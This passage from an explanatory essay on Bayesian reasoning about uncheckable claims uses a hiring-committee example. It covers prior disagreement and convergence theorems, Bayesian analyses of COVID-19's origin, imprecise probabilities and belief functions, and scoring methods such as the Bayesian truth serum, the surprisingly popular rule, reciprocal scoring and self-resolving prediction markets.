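This returns the degree of belief she already had. D'Agostini's example of the boxes is similar. Before anyone picks a box, the one with five white balls has a 1/6 chance of being picked. Afterwards, the contents of the chosen box are fixed and only the players' uncertainty remains. He accepts that some probabilities, including those for what is in the box, cannot be interpreted as propensities.

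Lewis's rule can help with some of the evidence. If the member knows that a referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to write warmly, both likelihoods for a warm letter are 1/2, and the letter should not change her belief. For ordinary referees, nobody knows the chances. The rule might also apply to a future result such as a good rating, if that result has a definite chance, but the committee would have to estimate the chance too.

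### What the committee may call its number

The colleague is right that the 0.45 is neither a frequency nor a known chance, and that a reasonable person could read the file and not accept it. These are good reasons not to write in the minutes that "candidates like this succeed 45 per cent of the time" or that "the file shows a 45 per cent chance of worth". The member could write instead that she began at 0.30, gave the work sample, the reference and the missed deadline ratios of 3, 1.6 and 0.4, and so believes to degree 0.45 that the candidate is worthy. A colleague can then dispute the ratio of 3 for the work sample, and the research on work samples gives good reason to do so.

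None of this justifies deciding without the number. If the committee refuses to state a degree of belief, it will still appoint or reject the candidate, and its members will still have relied on opinions about how common worthy candidates are and how much evidence a reference provides. Those opinions will be harder to find and correct. The objection is stronger against a court that takes Poisson's 0.94 from a table and applies it to the defendant. That court has mistaken an average for a judgement of the case, and giving the number a more accurate name would not correct the mistake.

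## Lasting disagreement, and whether to give a range instead of a number

Bayesians often say that differences between people's priors hardly matter in the long run, because shared evidence will bring their opinions together. Mathematicians have proved theorems to that effect, but only under conditions that a claim nobody can check may not meet.

### When shared evidence produces agreement

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result on when disagreement fades in 1962. Suppose two people see the same growing series of observations, both update by conditionalization, and agree at the start about which outcomes have probability 0. Each should then give probability 1 to their forecasts merging, which means the largest gap between their probabilities for claims about future observations shrinks towards zero. For example, if one person thinks a coin is probably fair and another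 thinks it is probably biased, they will give nearly the same probability to heads after enough tosses, provided neither has ruled out the other's view.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem in 1982 that covers hypotheses as well as forecasts. It assumes that any two ways the world might be differ in at least one piece of evidence that people will eventually receive. Each person should then expect, with probability 1, their degree of belief in a hypothesis to approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If people agree about what has probability 0, their degrees of belief will therefore also approach each other.

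Neither theorem gives a general limit on how long convergence takes, and neither helps someone whose prior is 0, since no evidence can raise it. Norton adds in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that such theorems need the addition rule to hold for infinite lists of alternatives, an assumption de Finetti did not accept.

The main difficulty for an uncheckable claim is Gaifman and Snir's condition about evidence, because two possible worlds may agree on everything anyone will ever observe and differ only in whether the accused did it. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem can still apply, but it guarantees agreement only about observations, which do not include whether the accused is guilty.

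If two hypotheses predict the same evidence, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them never change. Norton illustrates this with nineteenth-century experiments that tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The experiments found no motion. One explanation is that there is no ether. Another is that there is one, but the Earth happened to be at rest in it during every experiment. Both imply the same result, so the result cannot favour either, though the second seems contrived. A Bayesian can give the second explanation a low prior, but Norton objects that this takes "a curious prescience", because the prior has to be set at the right level before the evidence arrives.

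A committee can face the same problem. Suppose a candidate is worthy, coached to look worthy, or plainly unworthy. Ann gives these probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and Ben gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. They agree that a worthy or coached candidate would produce a strong work sample with probability 0.9. They also agree that a plainly unworthy one would do so with probability 0.3. The samples are independent given the type of candidate.

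| Evidence so far | Ann's belief in "worthy" | Ben's belief in "worthy" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One strong sample | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Enough to rule out "plainly unworthy" | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Every sample moves them further apart, even though they interpret it in the same way and both become more confident that she is worthy. Ann's odds on "worthy" against "coached" stay at 6 to 1, and Ben's stay at 2 to 5. They agree on every forecast. Both expect a strong sample with probability 0.72 before the first one, and with probability 0.90 by the end.

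More work samples will not help Ann and Ben, but a different test might. Suppose a worthy candidate passes an unannounced task with probability 0.9 and a coached candidate passes with probability 0.6. Each pass multiplies both members' odds that the candidate is worthy by 1.5. After ten passes, Ann's belief would be above 0.99 and Ben's would be 0.96. The committee should therefore look for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, if any exists.

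People who start from the same prior can also end up disagreeing. Cara and Dan both begin with a belief of 0.50 that a candidate is worthy. Cara thinks that worthy candidates get warm letters with probability 0.8 and unworthy ones with probability 0.4. Dan thinks that employers mostly praise the people they want to lose, so he reverses the two probabilities. Ten letters arrive, eight of them warm. Cara's belief rises to 0.97 and Dan's falls to 0.03, yet they give the same probability to the next letter being warm. Their beliefs correspond to the two mirror-image solutions that Poisson found in his jury figures. If nobody ever learns who is worthy, neither will discover that their likelihoods are wrong.

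### The origin of COVID-19

We may never know how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people. The main hypotheses are that it came from animals, perhaps ones sold at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, and that it escaped during research, most probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Several people have used Bayes' theorem to compare the two hypotheses, and their results differ enormously.

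Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, describes the best-known comparison. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions. It had concluded that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the question as a hobby, accepted.

Since nobody could look up the answer, they bet on the verdict of two judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. There were three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides argued for an hour and a half, followed by three hours of questions. Both judges decided in favor of an animal origin.

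Miller, Wilf, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer all worked out their own odds. The largest of the six results was about 10²³ times the smallest, but that figure exaggerates the disagreement. Miller had multiplied some twenty factors to get a probability for a leak of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵, and Alexander later wrote in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that these odds were "100% trolling". Without Miller, the largest result was about 10⁷ times the smallest. Without Wilf as well, it was 50 times the smallest, which is still enough to turn a belief of 0.80 into one of 0.07.

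The market made the biggest difference. About half of the first 40 or so known patients had a connection with it. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that since about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market, the probability that it would first appear there was 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, and that several later outbreaks in China had also started in markets. He eventually put the probability at about 1 in 10.

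The judges used 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 10,000, and their final odds were about 280 to 1 and 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin. If they had used Wilf's 1 in 10 and changed nothing else, both would have ended close to even odds. (Both said that their verdicts did not rest on the calculation, and one doubted that it was an appropriate method at all.)

Wilf also had a general objection to such extreme numbers. A DNA match might have a probability of one in a billion if the suspect is innocent and the laboratory made no mistake, but laboratories do make mistakes. The same applies to the market. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Miller's reasoning is wrong, and that in that case the probability of the first cases appearing at the market is 1/2. The overall probability is then

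0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051

or about 1 in 200. So the possibility of a mistake matters far more than the original 1 in 10,000. Alexander agrees in principle but warns against taking this too far. Someone who thinks of 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, and gives each a modest 1 per cent, will conclude that it has only a 37 per cent chance of rising.

An allowance for mistakes has to apply to both sides. Rootclaim treated one genetic feature of the virus as favouring a leak by a factor of about 20, though Wilf said he could have argued for a million. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that the judges had in effect averaged his cautious factors with Miller's extreme ones. If they did, the less cautious side gained an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

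Very strong evidence on both sides is another warning sign. Turing found that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1, so a ratio of 10,000 or more in its favour can occur at most once in 10,000 times. If an analysis contains a ratio of 10,000 for a leak and another of 10,000 against it, an event that rare has happened whichever hypothesis is true. A mistake in the analysis is usually a better explanation, although a search through dozens of features of a virus should be expected to turn up a few modest coincidences.

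Newer calculations have not settled the matter. The economist Andrew Levin multiplied four ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, to get odds of about 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. When asked whether this was sound, the statistician Andrew Gelman said he did not know. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, Gelman (2025) explains that the likelihoods are harder to estimate than the priors, because "lab leak" and "market" each cover many different stories and because somebody has to choose what counts as data. A committee considering "not worthy" faces the same difficulties.

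Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, starts with odds of 1 to 7 for a leak from one particular line of research. He multiplies them by 80 because the outbreak began in Wuhan, by 3.5 because nobody has found the animal that passed the virus on, and by 3 for each of three features of the virus and its early evolution. The result is about 1,100 to 1 for a leak. He then allows for priors that might be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, averages the resulting probabilities, and gets 85 to 1.

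The order of these steps matters. Suppose the initial odds are equally likely to be 1/70, 1/7 or 10/7. Applying the evidence to each and then averaging the probabilities gives about 300 to 1, while averaging the prior probabilities first gives about 2,500 to 1. Weissman applies the evidence first, which makes sense for a group whose members keep their own priors, and he describes his result as a kind of consensus. One person who is unsure which prior is right should average first, because the evidence also bears on which prior is right.

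Weissman's total also leaves out the cluster of cases at the market. He thinks such a cluster is only about 15 times more likely if the market was the source than if a visitor brought the virus there, and that other evidence counts against the market. If the cluster favoured an animal origin by a factor of 1,100, it would cancel his result. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the leading studies of the early cases, put the chance of a coincidence at 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

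Virologists who study the origins of pandemics mostly favour an animal source for Covid-19, while some American intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory leak with low to moderate confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group called an animal origin the best supported hypothesis but left the question open, partly because it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a leak. Resolving the disagreement would take new evidence rather than another calculation. The laboratory's records or an animal infected before the outbreak could provide it, since either would be far more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

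### How far the answer depends on the prior

The file with the work sample, reference and missed deadline had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.92. With that ratio fixed, the prior makes a large difference:

| Prior | Belief after reading the file |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 |

The priors differ by up to 0.40 and the results by up to 0.48, so the file has slightly widened the disagreement. Much stronger evidence would have narrowed it, since a ratio of 100 would move the same priors to between 0.92 and 0.99. The ratio is also uncertain. If the work sample has a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3, as research on hiring suggests, the lowest result falls from 0.18 to 0.11.

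### Reporting a set of probabilities

A member who cannot choose between priors of 0.1 and 0.5 may find 0.45 too precise. She could instead keep every prior in that range, apply Bayes' theorem to each, and report that her belief lies between 0.18 and 0.66. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Norton gives the example of rain tomorrow, where "between 0.5 and 0.7" may describe a person's belief better than 0.6.

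If degrees of belief are given as ranges, we cannot always say which of two claims is more probable. A belief between 0.8 and 0.9 is stronger than one between 0.1 and 0.2, but a belief between 0.3 and 0.7 is neither stronger nor weaker than one between 0.4 and 0.6, nor equal to it. Keynes had argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be compared.

A more serious problem is that a member who tries to begin with no assumptions, by keeping every prior between 0 and 1, can never learn anything. However strong the evidence, some of those priors are low enough to leave her belief near 0, and others are high enough to leave it near 1. She has to exclude some priors, and then she needs a reason for stopping at 0.1 and 0.5, which are two overly precise numbers in place of one.

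D'Agostini prefers to treat doubt about a degree of belief as one more uncertainty. A person may say "about 80 per cent", accept that it could be 75 or 85, and go as far as 70 or 90 with some reluctance. D'Agostini represents this by a triangle that runs from 70 to 90 per cent with its peak at 80, and averages over it. The triangle is symmetrical, so the average is 80 per cent. If the person would go down to 60 but no higher than 90, the average would be (60 + 80 + 90)/3, or about 77 per cent. Averaging always gives the committee a number it can use, but the committee can't tell from that number alone how wide the triangle was.

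### How much evidence there is

Keynes used the phrase "weight of evidence" for the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. Good and Turing's weight of evidence is different, and measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A probability leaves out Keynes's weight, since a new reference adds to that weight even if the probability stays the same.

A rule of Laplace's shows the difference. Suppose an urn may contain any share of white balls, and every share is equally probable at the start. After x white balls in n draws, with each ball returned to the urn, the probability that the next is white is

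(x + 1)/(n + 2)

If one of two balls drawn is white, the probability that the next is white is 1/2, and it is the same if 50 of 100 are white. But if the next ball is white, the first probability rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.505. A committee could therefore report, alongside its 0.45, an estimate of how much one more good reference would raise it. This would convey much of what Keynes wanted while keeping the single number.

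### Separating disbelief from ignorance

Norton thinks the addition rule causes the trouble. Because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, a low probability for one forces a high probability for the other. A low number therefore always means disbelief and cannot mean that a person has no idea. The statistician Glenn Shafer asked in 1976 how strongly anyone should believe that there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. A probability of 0.1 for life requires 0.9 for no life, which is far too confident. Giving each one half works as a neutral answer only when there are just two possibilities.

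Shafer's solution was the belief function, which he developed from work by Arthur Dempster. It begins by dividing a total of 1 among claims, and it may leave some of the total uncommitted. The belief in a claim A is then

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every claim B that implies A

where m(B) is the share given to exactly B. In Norton's version of the Sirius example, "life" gets 0.1, "no life" gets 0.1 and "life or no life" gets 0.8. The belief in life is 0.1 and the belief in no life is also 0.1, while the belief that one or the other is true is 1. The 0.8 represents ignorance.

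This works well for testimony. Suppose a referee is reliable with probability 0.8, and a letter from an unreliable referee gives the committee no information. If the referee writes that the candidate is worthy, the committee assigns 0.8 to "worthy" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. It assigns 0 to "not worthy" because nothing in the file supports that. If a second, independent and equally reliable referee agrees, the letters are uninformative only if both referees are unreliable, so the belief in "worthy" rises to 1 − 0.2², or 0.96.

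If the second referee says "not worthy" instead, the two cannot both be reliable. Dempster's rule removes that case, which had a probability of 0.64, and rescales the rest. "Worthy" and "not worthy" then each get 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, and 0.11 stays uncommitted.

A Bayesian given the first letter would also need a prior and the probability that an unreliable referee would write "worthy" anyway. If these are 0.30 and 0.50, the letter's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the posterior is 0.79. The belief function needs neither figure. This is useful when nobody knows them, but it is a weakness when a committee has good reason to think worthy candidates are rare, because the committee has no obvious way to include that knowledge except as another piece of evidence.

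De Finetti's bookmaker would face a sure loss if he believed a proposition to degree 0.1 and its negation to degree 0.1, but only because he had to accept either side of every bet. Someone who is free to refuse bets can offer to buy each ticket for 10p and decline to sell it for less than 90p. No set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

Norton has a similar answer to the argument from accuracy. Measured by squared error, beliefs of 0.1 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation always score 0.82, while beliefs of 0.5 in each always score 0.50, so the first pair looks worse. But this measure is based on reading 0.1 as "this is probably false". If 0.1 means "I have little evidence for this", the score penalizes the person for something they never asserted. Norton concludes that the choice of error measure in such arguments already assumes the addition rule.

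He goes further in the case of complete ignorance. Suppose a scribe has written an unknown sentence on a folded slip of paper, and someone then reports that the scribe made a mistake and wrote the opposite. A person who knew nothing about the sentence would have no reason to change her opinion. So if she is completely ignorant, she should have the same attitude to any claim as to its denial. Applied to "worthy", "just short" and "far short", this would require a probability of 1/2 for each, or 1.5 in total. Norton therefore gives every claim that is neither certain nor impossible the same value, "ignorance", which is not a number.

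This is a good description of knowing nothing, but few committees are in that position. D'Agostini observes that people who say "we don't know" will usually still reject 10 per cent as too low or too high. A committee that recorded "ignorance" for every claim would have nothing to compare with its threshold for an appointment.

### Elga's case for a single number

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges lead to bad decisions. His argument uses two bets, which could be two decisions for a committee. The committee can give the candidate a trial project, which gains 15 if she is worthy and loses 10 if she is not. It can also keep a temporary replacement on contract, which gains 15 if she is not worthy and loses 10 if she is. Doing both gains 5 whether or not she is worthy.

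If the degree of belief is p, the expected results are

trial project: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

replacement: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

The project is worthwhile if p is above 0.40, and the replacement is worthwhile if p is below 0.60. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so a member with a single degree of belief will never turn down both. But if her belief ranges from 0.18 to 0.66, some values in the range count against the project and others against the replacement. If she is allowed to refuse an option whenever some values in her range count against it, she could refuse first one and then the other, and so give up a guaranteed gain of 5.

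She could adopt a rule that if she refuses the project, she must accept the replacement. Elga objects that once she has refused the project, the replacement has exactly the same prospects for her as for someone who was never offered the project, so it is hard to see why the two people should choose differently. She could also pick one number from the range and use it for every decision, but then she would act just like someone with a single degree of belief.

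### Joyce's defence of ranges

James Joyce, who gave the argument from accuracy, defended ranges in the same year in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making*. He thinks thin or ambiguous evidence does not justify a precise degree of belief, and that adopting one commits a person to other opinions the evidence does not justify. For example, someone who treats every possible bias of a coin as equally probable must also treat every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally probable. She should therefore be 79 per cent sure that the number will fall outside the range from 40 to 60, which is a surprisingly definite forecast from someone who knows nothing about the coin.

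Joyce compares an imprecise opinion to a committee of imaginary judges, each with precise probabilities. The person holding the opinion believes whatever all the judges agree on. In the candidate's case, the judges disagree about whether she is worthy but agree that the file counts slightly in her favour. The range "0.18 to 0.66" does not show that agreement.

Joyce uses this to answer an objection from Roger White. Suppose somebody who knows whether the candidate is worthy writes the true statement, "worthy" or "not worthy", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. The member can't see which side is heads. She watches the coin land with "worthy" facing up. It has landed heads if and only if the candidate is worthy, so her belief in heads changes from exactly 0.50 to a range of 0.18 to 0.66. White finds it absurd that looking at a fair coin should make her less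 definite about how it landed. Joyce replies that she has learned that "the coin landed heads" and "the candidate is worthy" are either both true or both false, so her opinion about one should be as vague as her opinion about the other.

Joyce is more convincing about what the evidence supports, and Elga about how to act. A committee can follow both by reporting a range and then using one number from it to decide, as long as it doesn't present that number as the only one the evidence supports.

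### Known and unknown boxes

D'Agostini's choice between two boxes is a good test of these ideas. The open box has equal numbers of white and black balls, and the closed box has a hidden mix. He reports that scientists mostly have no preference, but that a majority of people in audiences with very responsible jobs often prefers the open box, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability explains this preference, but a range does. If the closed box might have any share of white balls from 0 to 1, someone who looks only at the worst case will avoid it for either colour.

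In this game, though, the caution has no basis. Somebody picked the closed box at random from six boxes with known contents, so drawing from it is equivalent to drawing from 15 white and 15 black balls. D'Agostini finds that people soon change their minds when he explains this.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's version, from 1961, is harder. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Nobody says how anyone chose the mixture, so there is no list of equally probable urns to average over, and a range describes the player's knowledge more honestly. Even so, a player who may choose the winning colour can protect herself, as Howard Raiffa pointed out. She tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black. If the share of red balls is r, her probability of winning is

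1/2 × r + 1/2 × (1 − r) = 1/2

whatever the mixture, the same as with the known urn.

A candidate is more like Ellsberg's unknown urn than D'Agostini's closed box, since nobody drew her at random from a set of people whose worth was on record. Unlike the player, the committee cannot toss a coin to decide whether it will profit from her being worthy or unworthy. It therefore has more reason to care how little it knows, and to report the range as well as the number. It can also report the prior above which it should appoint her, which is 0.34 if its threshold is 0.50 and the ratio is 1.92. Members who accept the ratio but disagree about the appointment should therefore be arguing about whether more than a third of such candidates are worthy.

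## Scoring judgements that cannot be compared with the truth

When committee members disagree about a candidate, it would help to know whose judgement is better. Weather forecasters can find out who is more accurate by comparing their forecasts with the weather. A committee that will never learn which candidates were worthy can test its members on other questions whose answers can be checked, or compare their judgements with each other's.

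### A good record on other questions

A person is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the statements prove true, so about 70 per cent of the claims they believe to degree 0.70 should be true. Calibration alone is a weak test. If 60 per cent of appointees get good ratings, someone who gives every appointee a 0.60 probability of a good rating is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Another person who gives half of them 0.90 and the rest 0.30, and is right about both proportions, is equally well calibrated and far more useful.

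The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is also the error measure used in the accuracy argument for coherence. A lower score is better. The first member scores 0.24 and the colleague 0.15.

The score also gives people no reason to exaggerate. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used a version in which points are good. The last column is the average for someone who is really 70 per cent sure of an answer:

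| Confidence reported | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | −11 | 3 |
| 70% | 16 | −24 | 4 |
| 80% | 21 | −39 | 3 |
| 100% | 25 | −75 | −5 |

Establishing a record takes many questions. If a well-calibrated member makes 20 separate forecasts at 0.70, anything from 10 to 18 correct would be unremarkable.

A person's record on questions that can be checked is evidence about their judgement on uncheckable ones only if the skill carries over. Some evidence suggests that it carries over between subjects. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency. They were well calibrated about elections, economic output and pandemics, and about events in simulated societies. In a new experiment, 17 of them were more accurate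 than the typical member of the public on questions that included the weather, vaccinations and oil prices.

Forecasters with a good record may still do badly on a new kind of question. In August 2020, a group of 22 forecasters with excellent records gave a median forecast of about 110,000 American deaths from COVID-19 in 2021. By the end of September 2021, the country had already reported almost 317,000 that year. Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, although part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. Questions that nobody can ever answer are likely to be hard.

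All this evidence comes from questions whose answers become known, which lets forecasters see their mistakes and correct them. A juror's record on such questions is probably most informative about their judgements of guilt, because weighing testimony is much the same task whether or not a DNA test later settles the case. A record is less informative about judgements of a candidate's worth. Two members may predict supervisors' ratings equally well, yet one may believe to degree 0.30 that a candidate is worthy and the other to degree 0.80, because they disagree about what a good rating shows.

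### The Bayesian truth serum

The simplest way to score people against each other is to pay them when their answers match. This encourages conformity. A member who thinks a candidate is not worthy, but expects her colleague to say "worthy", will earn more by saying "worthy" too.

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a better method in the journal *Science*, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. For a question with two possible answers, someone who gives answer k scores

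log(x_k / g_k) + α × [x₁ × log(p₁/x₁) + x₂ × log(p₂/x₂)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the panel that give each answer, and p₁ and p₂ are this person's predictions of those shares. The term g_k is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for answer k, found by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and converting back. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

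The part in square brackets is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and people do best by predicting what they really expect. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the panel predicted, whether or not most people give it.

Members can expect to score best by answering honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's, just as one ball drawn from an urn is evidence about the rest. A member who finds a candidate worthy should expect that opinion to be more common than a colleague who disagrees would. Each member therefore expects the panel to underestimate how many people share her opinion, so her honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common.

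Take a large panel whose members are generous. If a candidate is worthy, 90 per cent of them will think so, and if she is not, 55 per cent still will. They all know these figures and begin with a prior of 0.50. A member who finds her worthy then believes it to degree 0.62 and predicts that 77 per cent will agree. One who finds her unworthy believes to degree 0.18 that she is worthy and predicts that 61 per cent will call her worthy. Using natural logarithms, the first part of the score comes out like this:

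| Answer given | Score if she is worthy | Score if she is not | Average expected by a member who finds her worthy | Average expected by a member who finds her unworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worthy" | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| "Not worthy" | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of member do best by giving their real opinion. The organiser can calculate every score from the answers and predictions alone, without knowing the prior, the 90 per cent or the 55 per cent. The organiser does need to know such figures in the original version of peer prediction, a related method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005.

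Prelec's proof requires a large panel whose members share a prior, treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's, and expect the others to answer honestly. People with the same opinion must also draw the same conclusions from it. A member who considers herself a contrarian breaks these conditions, because she doesn't expect others to share her views and may earn more by hiding them. Karger and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Frank and others which found that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. More honest answers are useful, but they can still be wrong.

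### The surprisingly popular answer

In the 2017 paper, Prelec and colleagues use the same two questions to look for the correct answer. They choose the answer that more people give than the panel predicted.

Suppose 55 per cent of the generous panel say "worthy". On average, its members had predicted that about 70 per cent would say so (0.55 × 77 + 0.45 × 61). "Not worthy" has 45 per cent of the votes when the panel expected 30, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, although most members voted "worthy".

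Members don't know whether the candidate is worthy, so each predicts a "worthy" vote between 55 and 90 per cent. The actual figure is 90 per cent if she is worthy, which makes the predictions too low, and 55 per cent if she is not, which makes them too high. In both cases, the correct answer always gets a larger share of the vote than members predict on average, provided that they answer according to their evidence and share a correct view of how people vote in each case.

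The paper's main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. As a result, the panel predicts more yes votes than there are, and the rule picks "no".

Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3 and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, and nobody could tell which is which from the votes and confidences. But the predictions distinguish the two questions, averaging 81 per cent yes votes for the first and 42 per cent for the second.

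The researchers tested the rule on 490 items with known answers:

| Subject | People | Items |
|---|---|---|
| American state capitals | 51 business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people at MIT | 50 for each group |
| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Whether a skin lesion is malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Whether an artwork costs over $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students | 90 for each group |

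The rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Compared with a majority vote, it reduced errors by 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits and so their predictions gave the rule little information.

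The art study is the closest to the problem a committee faces. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when about 25 per cent of the panel voted for it. A hiring panel whose members all know that outstanding candidates are rare could overlook one in the same way.

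These results are impressive, and Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for claims that nobody can verify, including legal disputes and artistic merit. But people have often found out that they or their friends were wrong about a capital city, and this helps them predict other people's mistakes. Nobody has learned in this way how often a panel calls unworthy people "worthy". Suppose the generous panel is mistaken about itself, and in fact 55 per cent of its members vote "worthy" when a candidate is worthy and 30 per cent do when the candidate is not. A vote of 55 per cent would then show that the candidate is worthy, but the rule would give "not worthy" because the panel predicted 70 per cent.

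Prelec and colleagues also accept that the rule can do no better than people's evidence allows, and suggest wording the question to reflect this limit. A committee could ask, "Given this file, is it more likely than not that she is worthy?"

### Predicting what another panel will say

Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for questions such as how many lives a policy would save. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. Since forecasters expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best guess about its forecast should be close to their best guess about the truth.

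The first experiment used questions with answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed to be closest to the actual outcomes and another to be closest to a panel of superforecasters, while the third entered a lottery. The table shows the median error, measured from the lottery group's average in units of that group's standard deviation, so a lower number is better:

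| How people could win | Median error |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters, competing on the outcomes | −0.87 |

The group competing to predict the superforecasters did as well as the group competing to predict the outcomes. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of forecasts, the group predicting outcomes did slightly better, at −0.61 against −0.51. However, the superforecasters were also competing for prizes that depended on the outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people work hard to match a panel that has an incentive to be accurate, but it does not test two panels that have only each other to predict.

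In the second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government did not adopt. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the teams could read the same news and the same epidemiological models. Both teams rated a strict three-week stay-at-home order as one of the most effective policies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, though most real orders were less strict. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey also admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

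Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Suppose a panel member discovers that a candidate copied her work sample. If the other panel is unlikely to notice, the member will score higher by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. For a hiring panel of five, the probability is 59 per cent, so a committee should ask its members separately for facts that others may have missed.

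*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a later paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. The second use is closer to judging worth, since no later outcome can show how insightful an explanation was.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays people according to what happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays according to its own last forecast. It works as follows:

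1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed small probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid for how much they improved on the previous forecast, with the final forecast standing in for the truth.

If the previous forecast was a, this person's forecast is q and the final one is r, the payment is

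r × log(q/a) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − a)]

Suppose the market stands at 0.30 and a member moves it to 0.45. She earns 0.15 if the final forecast is 0.60 and loses 0.11 if it is 0.20.

The last person has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some evidence of their own, so their forecast should be the best informed. But an early forecaster might try to mislead later ones to pull the final forecast towards her own. To limit this, the people near the end receive a flat fee. Everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is then followed by several people with evidence of their own, so a false report has little influence on the result.

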